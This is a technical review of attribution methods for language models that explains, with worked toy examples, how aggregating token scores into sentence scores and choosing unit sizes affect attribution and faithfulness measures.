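# Sentence-level and token-level attribution for language models: what aggregating an explanation loses and gains

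## Attribution scores and the units they are given to

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of a language model's input influenced a particular output. The model may be a classifier, which picks a label for a text, or a generator such as a chatbot, which continues a text. Both take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as single items. They compute the output in so many arithmetical steps that nobody can find the reason for it by inspecting the model, yet people often need the reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who has to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and of American lenders, who are legally required to state their principal reasons for turning an applicant down.

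A sentiment classifier labels this short film review negative: "The film is long. The acting is not good. I left early." An attribution for that label can give one score to each of the twelve words, or one to each of the three sentences. A piece of input that receives a single score is called a unit. The granularity of the attribution is the size of its units, fine if they are small and coarse if they are large.

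### Five ways to get a score

The most direct way is leave-one-out: delete a unit, run the model again, and take the change in the output as that unit's score. Suppose the classifier gives the whole review a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and that edits to its second sentence have the effects below. (These are invented figures.)

| Second sentence after the edit | Probability of "negative" |
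|---|---|
| The acting is not good. | 0.90 |
| The acting is good. | 0.55 |
| The acting is not. | 0.88 |
| The acting is. | 0.70 |
| (whole sentence deleted) | 0.70 |

Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.35, so "not" scores 0.35, while "good" scores only 0.02. The whole sentence scores 0.20, less than "not" alone, because deleting "not" leaves praise in the review, whereas deleting the sentence leaves no opinion of the acting.

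In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied leave-one-out to three networks that judged the sentiment of film reviews, and found that scores can also be negative. The most accurate network did better on "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labelled as negative sentiment, when "revelatory" was deleted. Leave-one-out can miss redundant evidence. If the second and third sentences were each enough to determine the label, deleting either one would change almost nothing, so both would score near zero.

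Deleting many units at once partly gets round this. In LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, one makes a large number of random deletions, records the model's output for each mutilated text, gives more weight to texts that stay close to the original, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here z₁ is 1 if the first unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and φ₁ is that unit's score. A formula of this kind is an additive surrogate, which stands in for the model and predicts its output as the sum of the scores of the units present. The method also works for models that generate text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a surrogate to the probability of a chatbot's answer. In one example, it needed only 32 random deletions for a context of 98 sentences.

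A sum of separate effects can match the model's output for some texts but not others. The probability for "The acting is." is 0.70. Adding "not" alone raises it by 0.18, and adding "good" alone lowers it by 0.15, so a sum would give the full sentence 0.73. The model's actual probability is 0.90. The difference of 0.17 is an interaction, the part of the units' joint effect that the sum of their separate effects leaves out. No set of additive scores can therefore reproduce the first four rows of the table. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

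An additive score has to divide the effects of interactions among the units, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, divides them equally. To compute it, one adds the units one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With the other words held in place, "not" contributes 0.18 if it is added before "good" and 0.35 if it is added after, an average of 0.265. "Good" contributes −0.15 if it is added first and 0.02 if it is added second, an average of −0.065. The two scores add up to 0.20, the exact change in output from "The acting is." to "The acting is not good." Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanations that add up exactly in this way and also have two other properties: missing units score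 zero, and a unit's score never falls when its contribution grows. They named these values SHAP when applied to model predictions and presented several ways to approximate them. The approximations matter because the number of subsets doubles with every unit. The review has 4,096 subsets of words and eight subsets of sentences.

Other methods delete nothing. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers moves. The gradient at the actual input can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat; at an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for the climb. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to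 start from a blank input in which every number is zero, move to the real input in a straight line, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real input x and its output on the blank input x′. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the blank input matches no actual text, but they defend it because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, which makes zero a natural limit of unimportance.

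Attention weights require the least extra computation of any source of scores, since the model produces them anyway. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these weights set how much each earlier token feeds into the processing of the present one, and many parallel "heads" each have their own set. One can average the weights that a token receives over all heads and use the result as its score. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) summarises an old dispute over whether attention weights explain anything: Jain and Wallace found that altering the weights in classifiers often barely changed the predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that this does not fully refute an explanatory role. For generators, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that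 plain attention scores are accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. They got better results by using deletions to learn how much each head should count. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head's weight fell on the three distances in the match report, while the weight of two others fell on seemingly unrelated text.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method relies on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a unit to be absent. Comparisons of sentence scores with token scores therefore need to use the same method for both, or a difference between methods can be mistaken for a difference between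 unit sizes.

### Influence and support

All five methods are meant to measure influence, or whether a piece of text changed the output. A citation in a chatbot's answer is usually meant to show support, which means that the cited text backs up the claim. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call influence contributive attribution and support corroborative attribution.

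A text can influence a model's output without supporting it. Suppose the first sentence of the review says the film is long, and a chatbot therefore summarizes the review as "The reviewer fell asleep." The sentence influenced the summary but doesn't support it. A search for influence would find the sentence the chatbot misread, even though a search for support would find nothing, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite around influence.

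A document can easily support a statement without having influenced it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer without using any document, then cite one that contains the same answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that a citation is faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

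Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copying words from a model's answer into another document would change which document the model cited. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. They pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved in this way for 52 of 371 cited sentences on a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 25 of 864 on a set based on web pages. So some citations follow matching words. The test doesn't show what influenced the original answer. To find that out, one would have to delete the Ledger article and see whether the answer changes.

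### Faithfulness and plausibility

An account of influence can look right and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Highlighting "not good" in the film review is highly plausible. But if the classifier has merely learned that reviewers who write "film" are harsher than those who write "movie", that explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight "film", even though this would look absurd to a reader.

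Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Although the explanation looked wrong, it accurately reflected what the classifier had learned from flawed data.

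An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is harder to catch. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the model, even though the highlighted tokens had no bearing on what the model did. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap in real models. The models whose attributions best matched human reasons often did poorly on a measure of faithfulness to their internal workings.

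The warning applies to granularity. People find whole sentences easier to read than scattered words, so switching to sentences may make an attribution more plausible without changing its faithfulness. There is also no single agreed measure of faithfulness. The usual tests delete or keep the highest-scored units and measure the effect on the output, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three accepted criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

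### A choice of size at both ends

Nothing in the model determines which unit to score. Li and colleagues erased single numbers from the list that represents a word. In ContextCite, a unit can be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the choice to the application, though they mostly use sentences themselves. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue for sentences because tokens are noisy and ambiguous on their own, whereas a sentence expresses a complete thought. The word "good" in the film review supports their argument, since on its own it suggests the wrong sentiment. But the argument is about what makes sense to a reader, and it doesn't establish whether the model treats a sentence as a single unit.

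An attribution also needs a target, which is the part of the output it explains. For a classifier the target is the label, so there is little to choose. For a generator it can be one token, a phrase or the whole response. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system's output token by token and attributed the German "morgen" mostly to the English "morning". ContextCite can explain any span of the response, using the probability of that span given everything before it. If a chatbot sums up the review as "The reviewer disliked the acting and walked out", the review's second sentence should score high for "disliked the acting", the third for "walked out", and both for the whole summary.

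The log-probability of a generated sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an attribution score is a change in log-probability, then the effect of deleting some input on the whole generated sentence is the sum of its effects on each token in that sentence. But the effect of deleting a whole sentence from the input does not generally equal the sum of the effects of deleting its words one at a time.

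A single system may also use units of different sizes. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims back through long conversations with chatbots that use tools. It computes attribution on tokens, scores sentences as blocks to reduce the effect of attention spikes on punctuation, and reports whole turns, giving each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. The text being traced starts as a short span, such as an airline agent's promise of a full refund, and becomes an entire turn once the trace moves back a step.

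There is evidence that the smallest unit is a poor default for citing text that supports a claim. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models cite documents cut into chunks of between one and 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, and used another model to grade the citations. Grades were lowest for chunks of one or two sentences and usually highest for chunks of four to eight. Their explanation is that a lone sentence often lacks something the claim depends on, such as the name of the person it is about. But the models wrote these citations themselves, so the result does not apply to scores that measure influence.

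When attribution measures influence, replacing token scores with sentence scores could make the explanation describe the model better, worse, or just differently. The film review shows why intuition is a poor guide here. Summing the leave-one-out scores of "not" and "good", and counting every other word as zero, gives the second sentence a score of 0.37, but deleting the whole sentence gives 0.20. The sum overestimates how much deleting the sentence changes the classifier's output, while the 0.20 alone doesn't show that the sentence's effect depends on "not".

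## How token scores become sentence scores

The second sentence of the film review scored 0.37 when its word scores were added up and 0.20 when the whole sentence was deleted. Both figures came from leave-one-out on the same classifier, so the whole difference comes from adding up word scores instead of deleting the sentence at once. There are several ways to turn token scores into a sentence score, and which of them works depends on the method that produced the token scores and on whether the words in the sentence act together.

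### A token score is already an aggregate

Gradient methods produce a separate value for each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a token's embedding. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to pool these values into one score per token: adding them, multiplying each by the matching number in the embedding and then adding (the dot product), or taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose a token has only two values, 0.3 and −0.4. Their sum is −0.1, which suggests that the token weakly opposes the label. Their L2 norm is 0.5, which suggests that the token matters a good deal but doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the label.

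Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the mean and the L2 norm as ways to pool scores over the embedding for five attribution methods. Their classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a test called comprehensiveness, they deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the drop in the model's probability, with a bigger drop counting as better. When the scores explained the predicted label, the L2 norm beat the mean for all five methods, by 0.006 to 0.033. When the scores explained the model's loss (its error against the correct label), the mean did slightly better for two of the five. On the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-scoring words, neither was consistently better.

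Zaman and Belinkov distrust deletion tests because a text with words removed is unlike the model's training data. They instead give the model a sentence and its translation and check whether matching words get similar scores. For one method, gradient times input, the correlation was 0.06 using the mean and 0.72 using the L2 norm. This gap may overstate the norm's advantage. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that the size of an embedding largely reflects properties such as the word's frequency. A word and its translation tend to be about equally frequent, so some of the agreement could come from frequency.

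A word can also consist of several tokens. A tokenizer might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", so a word score needs a second round of pooling. Zaman and Belinkov had a similar problem when the English "8pm" matched two German words, "20" and "Uhr"; they added the two scores. A sentence score built from gradients may therefore be the third aggregate in a row, and later rounds can't recover a sign lost in the first.

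### Sum, mean, maximum and direct scores

Write s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the scores of the n tokens in a sentence. There are three usual pooled sentence scores:

sum = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

A direct sentence score skips the tokens. One treats the sentence as a single unit and applies the attribution method to that. With leave-one-out, this means deleting the sentence:

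direct = v(whole text) − v(text without the sentence)

where v is the model's output for whatever text is left.

Summing token scores to score longer spans is a long-standing practice. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) used it to get phrase and sentence scores from LIME and three gradient methods, all of which produce only word scores. *TokenShapley* (2025), which traces a model's response back to its context, sums over both the tokens of the response and the tokens of the context sentence. It cites the linearity of Shapley values, which means that the value for a sum of outputs is the sum of the values for each output. This justifies summing over the response tokens, which are outputs. But the context tokens are inputs, and linearity doesn't guarantee that the sum of their values equals the Shapley value of the sentence as a whole.

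Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, split the prompt and the generated text into sentences and average the token scores for every pair of sentences. When they score input by perturbing it (removing or altering it), they perturb whole sentences because this is more efficient. Ye and colleagues work with prompts made of worked examples. They sum gradient scores over the tokens of each example, and also report results with the maximum, but they erase each example as a whole. In both studies, any comparison between gradients and perturbation is therefore also a comparison between scores pooled from tokens and scores computed directly for a whole sentence or example.

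The argument for using the maximum token score as the sentence score is that a single word can be decisive. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) explains that, when scores are pooled over an answer's tokens, taking the maximum gives a high score to a document that contributes highly to at least one token, while taking the mean favors a document that contributes highly to all of them.

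### Length and sign

Averaging token scores gives a low score to a long sentence in which only a few tokens matter. If one token in a 40-token sentence scores 0.8 and the rest score zero, the mean is 0.02. A four-token sentence whose scores total 0.2 has a mean of 0.05, so it ranks higher even though it has a quarter of the total influence. Contracts and medical notes contain many long sentences in which only one number matters.

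Summing has the opposite problem. Forty tokens with a meaningless 0.02 each also add up to 0.8. The problem is worst with unsigned scores, since adding a word can never lower the total. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* pooled one of its gradient methods with the L2 norm and then summed over words, so under that method no phrase could score lower than any part of itself. Signed noise partly cancels, but if the errors are independent, the typical error of the total still grows with the square root of the length, and long sentences will be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Taking the maximum also tends to give long sentences higher scores, because they have more chances of containing one stray high score. Experiments can miss these effects if their units are about equally long, as in one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, where every example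 was four letters and an answer.

Suppose a reviewer writes "The acting is superb but the plot is hopeless", and for the label "negative" the word "hopeless" scores 0.6 and "superb" scores −0.6. The sum and mean are both zero, while the maximum is 0.6. If deleting the sentence would leave the output unchanged, zero correctly describes the effect of removing it. But zero is a poor measure of whether the model used the sentence, and most readers will take it to mean that the model didn't.

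One response is to set negative scores to zero, or clip them. Walker and Ewetz do this before they trace influence from the prompt through the sentences a model has already generated. They show a case in which keeping negative scores made signs flip repeatedly along the chain until the influence of key prompt sentences vanished. But in that case they had also switched off the step that makes the scores for each generated sentence add up to one. A larger comparison, on 100 inputs and a model with 8 billion parameters, separates the two changes. With that step already off, keeping negative scores raised a deletion-based measure (lower is better) from 0.212 to 0.214 for one method and from 0.346 to 0.354 for another, so it made results only slightly worse on average. Clipping also doesn't help with the reviewer's sentence, because Walker and Ewetz average over tokens before they clip, and the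 0.6 and −0.6 cancel in that average.

### Words that change each other's effect

Length and sign would cause trouble even if every word acted alone. Words often don't. Imagine a cruder classifier than the one in the earlier table, whose score for "negative" can fall below zero when a text reads as praise. (These figures are invented too.)

| Words present | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
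| "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | 0.7 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2 and "good" a score of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These scores add up to 1.8, but removing both words changes the output by only 0.7.

The excess comes from the interaction between the two words, here 0.7 − 0.1 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Deleting either word removes the interaction, so each word's leave-one-out score includes it in full. The sum of the two scores therefore counts it twice and comes to 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8.

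Shapley values split the 1.1 interaction between "not" and "good" in half. "Not" gets 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65, and "good" gets −0.5 + 0.55 = 0.05. These add up to 0.7, as they should. But the 0.05 makes "good" look mildly negative or almost irrelevant, when on its own it pushes hard towards praise. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a real sentiment classifier's prediction for a film review containing "never forget". "Forget" by itself pointed towards a negative verdict, and much of the positive prediction came from its interaction with "never".

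Gradient methods divide along the same line. Give each word a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), n for "not" and g for "good". This formula reproduces the table:

f(n, g) = 0.1n − 0.5g + 1.1ng

With both dials at 1, the gradient is 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2 for n and −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6 for g. Gradient times input therefore gives the leave-one-out scores and the same inflated total. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while both dials turn from 0 to 1 together, so the interaction counts at half strength on average, and the scores are 0.65 and 0.05, the Shapley values. (The match is exact only for formulas like this one, without squares or other curves in a single dial.)

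For integrated gradients, the sum of the word scores is an exact sentence score. If a single variable scales up all the words in a sentence together, instead of a separate variable for each word, the method gives that variable exactly the sum of the word scores. But this doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Among the gradient methods that Ye and colleagues tested, integrated gradients was the least accurate at identifying the decisive example in a prompt.

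Interactions can also be negative, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Suppose a sentence calls a film "dull and tedious", and either adjective is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Deleting either adjective alone changes nothing, so their leave-one-out scores sum to zero, but deleting both lowers the score by 1. Shapley values give each adjective 0.5.

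| Sentence score | "not good", leave-one-out | "not good", Shapley | "dull and tedious", leave-one-out | "dull and tedious", Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean over the two words | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direct | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.0 |

Summed leave-one-out scores can thus be far too high or far too low, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. A direct score is right in both cases, but only because the interacting words are in the same sentence. If "dull" were in one sentence and "tedious" in the next, deleting either sentence alone would not change the model's output.

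Redundant evidence can also come from the model's defaults instead of the text. Ye and colleagues gave language models prompts in which nearly all the worked examples fitted two rules and a single example showed which rule was right. In one task, the model had to copy either the letter at a certain position or the letter that differed from the others. Without the decisive example, the small model Gemma-2-2B still got 98% of questions right when the position rule was correct, but only 0.5% when the other rule was, so it evidently followed the position rule by default. Direct erasure ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of cases, presumably because the model didn't need it for about half the questions. On a task with a weaker default (34.5% against 65.5%), erasure ranked it first in 92.2% of cases. The default can't be the full explanation, though, because on a third task it was about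 as weak (68.5% against 31.5%) and erasure ranked the decisive example first in only 51.1% of cases.

### Words that need another sentence

With Shapley values the summed word scores have matched the direct score so far. They stop matching when a sentence's words depend on words elsewhere. For a text of M units, the Shapley value of unit j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

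The sum runs over every set T of units that does not contain j. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in T come before j, and the second is what j adds to T.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply this formula to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. Each group enters or leaves as a block, and M becomes the number of groups, which gives the direct score in Shapley form. Going from 50 inputs to five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. The alternative is to add up the single-input values inside each group, which they call post-grouped Shapley.

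Adding up token Shapley values can give different sentence scores from computing Shapley values for whole sentences. For example, a fraud filter might score the text "Wire the money. Do it today." as 1 if "wire", "money" and "today" are all present, and 0 otherwise. When these three words are added in a random order, the score rises from 0 to 1 with the last one. Each word is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which gives the first sentence a total of 2/3 and the second 1/3. When whole sentences are added instead, each is last in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

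This toy filter is more general than it looks. As *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) explains, one can write any set of outputs in exactly one way as a combination of all-or-nothing effects like the filter's, each appearing only if every member of some set of words is present. The effects in "not good" are 0.1 for "not", −0.5 for "good" and 1.1 for the pair. Shapley values of combined effects simply add, so it is enough to work out the gap for one effect. Let its size be c, and suppose it needs k words, m of them in the sentence of interest, spread over g sentences in all. The summed word values give the sentence c × m/k, and the direct value gives it c/g:

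direct − sum = c × (1/g − m/k)

For the first sentence of the fraud message this is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

The formula shows which interactions create a gap. If all the words are in one sentence, both fractions are 1 and the gap is zero, which is why "not good" produced no gap. An interaction between two words in different sentences also produces none, because each sentence gets half either way. A gap occurs only when an interaction involves at least three words, spread unevenly over at least two sentences. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) reached the general result in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, while studying which groups of inputs improve a model's accuracy. Interactions within a group cancel, as do two-way interactions between groups, but some mixture of the higher-order ones remains.

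Au and colleagues suggest using this remainder to measure how much higher-order interaction between groups a model has learned. A large remainder is good evidence of such interaction, but a small one doesn't rule it out. An effect that needs two words from each of two sentences leaves no remainder (1/2 − 2/4 = 0), nor does an effect that needs one word from each of three sentences. Effects with opposite signs can also offset each other.

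Jullum and colleagues prove that values computed directly for groups equal values summed from their members if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. The first condition is stricter than necessary, because two-way interactions between groups don't break this agreement. The second matters because they handle missing inputs by averaging the output over the values those inputs would probably have, given the inputs that are present. If sentences are correlated, knowing one changes what to expect of the others. When an attribution method deletes text instead, independence no longer matters and only the interactions do.

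Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations with ten numerical inputs in three or five groups. For a linear model, the two scores still agreed after products of inputs from different groups were added, as the algebra predicts, provided the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, the scores differed. A second model had non-linear terms of the form ab + ab² + ba², where a and b come from different groups, and its scores differed widely even with independent inputs. They should have agreed, because each term involves only two inputs. Jullum and colleagues attributed the difference to the non-linear interactions, but sampling error may be the real cause, since they estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws and terms like ab² vary a lot from draw to draw.

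Summing token scores gives the fraud message's sentences 2/3 and 1/3 of the credit, while computing Shapley values for the sentences directly gives them half each. Removing either sentence stops the filter from flagging the message, which is a reason to prefer the equal split. If the first sentence had nine trigger words and the second had one, summing would give the first 90% of the credit, although the filter would need both just as much. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, since it isn't a proper Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute.

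The direct score of a sentence depends on where the other sentence boundaries fall. If the writer had put "wire" and "money" in separate sentences, the message would have three sentences with 1/3 each. The score of the sentence with "today" would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, even though neither its wording nor the filter's treatment of it had changed. Its summed word score would stay the same. In practice, software often sets the boundaries (Walker and Ewetz split at line breaks and then run a standard sentence splitter), and it would be odd for one sentence's importance to depend on how a program divides another.

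People who work with tabular data mostly prefer the direct score. A category such as the make of a car often enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, and users want one score for the make. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' Shapley values "a common misconception". In a toy example in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), the summed score changed sign depending on how the columns encoded the category, and it often had the opposite sign to the true value. The argument for the direct score is stronger for tables than for text, because a car's make is a single fact however many columns encode it, while a sentence boundary can be a matter of style.

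The Owen value gives word scores that add up to the direct sentence score. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes it as an average over the order in which groups join and the order in which members join within their group. When the groups are sentences, all of one sentence's words join before any word from the next sentence. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) presents it as a second division, which splits each group's value among its members and keeps the total. In the fraud message, "today" gets 1/2, and "wire" and "money" get 1/4 each, so the three words have unequal scores even though they are equally necessary.

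### What each recipe discards

None of the four sentence scores shows which part of the sentence produced it. For the maximum, this is easy to fix by reporting the highest-scoring token along with its score. But the maximum depends on only that token, so a sentence with ten tokens at 0.3 ranks below a sentence with a single token at 0.4. It also hides negative scores, so a sentence whose tokens are all strongly negative except for one neutral word gets a score of zero.

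Summing or averaging token scores preserves the net sign but hides the positive and negative scores that cancel, and averaging also loses the total. Taking an L2 norm over the embedding discards the sign before the token scores are aggregated. How a sum treats interactions between words depends on the type of token score. Leave-one-out scores count a two-word interaction twice, while Shapley values count it once but split it equally between the words, so it looks like two separate contributions.

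A direct score includes every interaction inside the sentence but doesn't show them separately. "The acting is not good" and "The acting is dreadful" could both score 0.7, although only the first becomes praise if one word is removed. Telling these sentences apart requires reporting the interaction between "not" and "good", which is 1.1, alongside the word scores. Fumagalli and colleagues compute such values, but they acknowledge that the number of interactions grows exponentially and that people will need help reading them. A 40-token sentence has 780 pairs of tokens, not counting triples and larger groups.

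## How the size of the unit changes a faithfulness score

The usual deletion tests may not show which of two attributions describes the model better if one scores words and the other scores sentences. The tests remove different amounts of text for each, in steps of different sizes, and these differences can affect the result more than the scores do.

### Five tests on one review

Take a review of 100 words, made up of five sentences with 20 words each. Every sentence contains one decisive word. A classifier scores the review for "negative" with this invented formula:

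s = 0.01 + 0.14 × (decisive words present) + 0.002 × (other words present)

The whole review scores 0.90. Removing three decisive words brings the score below 0.5, which flips the label to "positive." Because the formula is additive, leave-one-out attribution is exact for both words and sentences. It assigns 0.14 to each decisive word, 0.002 to every other word and 0.178 to each sentence. Any difference between the two attributions' faithfulness scores therefore comes from the size of the units.

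The two best-known tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. If R is the text that an explanation selects from the input x, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed R. Low sufficiency is the good result, since it means that R alone nearly reproduces the score.

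| | Top word | Top sentence | Top 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.730 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.750 | 0.712 | 0.160 |

If each explanation selects only its top unit, the sentence-level explanation scores better on both tests because it removes or keeps 20 words instead of one. Its margin of 0.038 equals the contribution of the 19 unimportant words. If the word-level explanation may also select 20 words, it scores much better than the sentence-level one.

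For generators, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop, a measure closely related to comprehensiveness. It is how much the log-probability of the response falls when they remove the k highest-scoring sources. Because k counts sources, k = 1 can mean one word or one long sentence. Rezaee and colleagues work with chatbots that don't reveal probabilities, so they have the model write a new text from the altered input and measure how well that text preserves the sentence they want to explain.

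Any single cut-off is arbitrary, so many studies remove the units one after another, highest score first, and average the drop over all N steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write this area over the perturbation curve as

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ s(x) − s(x without the top i units) ]

with i running from 1 to N. For the review, the word order gets 0.777 and the sentence order 0.534. As the units grow, the curve has fewer points and falls in bigger jumps.

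A simpler summary of the same curve is the share of the text removed before the prediction flips:

flip share = words removed when the label first changes / words in the text

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) lists a test of this kind, which removes tokens from the highest score down until the prediction changes. The less text removed, the better the score. Removing words by score flips the label after three words, or 3% of the text. Removing sentences by score takes three sentences, or 60%, and couldn't take fewer because no sentence holds more than one decisive word. If all five decisive words were in the same sentence, removing sentences would flip the label after 20%, while removing words would still take 3%.

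The fifth test doesn't look only at the top of the ranking. It removes units at random many times and checks whether the scores predict what happens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score:

LDS = ρ( actual outputs, predicted outputs )

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation over all the random removals, and each prediction comes from adding up the scores of the units involved. In the example, word scores predict random word removals perfectly and sentence scores predict random sentence removals perfectly, so both get an LDS of 1. By this test the two attributions are equally good, though by the flip share one is 20 times better than the other.

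With real models, larger units tend to raise the correlation. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite on single words instead of sentences, its LDS was lower. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which makes a sum a worse approximation. So the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the word scores are badly chosen. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap in how closely different models' attributions agree for the same input. Median agreement was 0.451 for sentence deletions and 0.168 for single-word deletions, and measurement noise did not explain the difference. This result measures agreement between models rather than faithfulness, but it is another reason not to treat a higher correlation for sentences as evidence of a better attribution. A fair comparison would have both attributions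 predict the effects of the same removals.

### The amount of text removed

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency falls as the share of selected words grows. A larger selection therefore scores better on both tests, whatever words it contains. Zaman and Belinkov likewise object that scores aren't comparable across datasets if the number of selected words differs.

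Setting the cut-off as a percentage of tokens is better than counting units, but sentences don't fit the usual percentages. DeYoung and colleagues, and later Zhao and Aletras, average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the 100-word review, where each sentence has 20 words, the first three cut-offs are smaller than a sentence. Rounding up gives the sentence explanation 20 words, compared with one, five or ten for the word explanation, while rounding down gives it none. The 50% cut-off equals two and a half sentences.

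### The number of steps

The number of steps can change the area under a deletion curve even when its shape stays the same. All five sentences of the review matter equally, so their ranking is arbitrary and deleting them one by one gives a straight line. Deleting words in a random order also gives a straight line on average, with the same endpoints, but AOPC is 0.534 for the sentences and 0.449 for the words. AOPC averages the drop after each step, and on a straight line with N steps this average is (N + 1)/(2N) of the total drop, which is 60% for five steps and 50.5% for a hundred.

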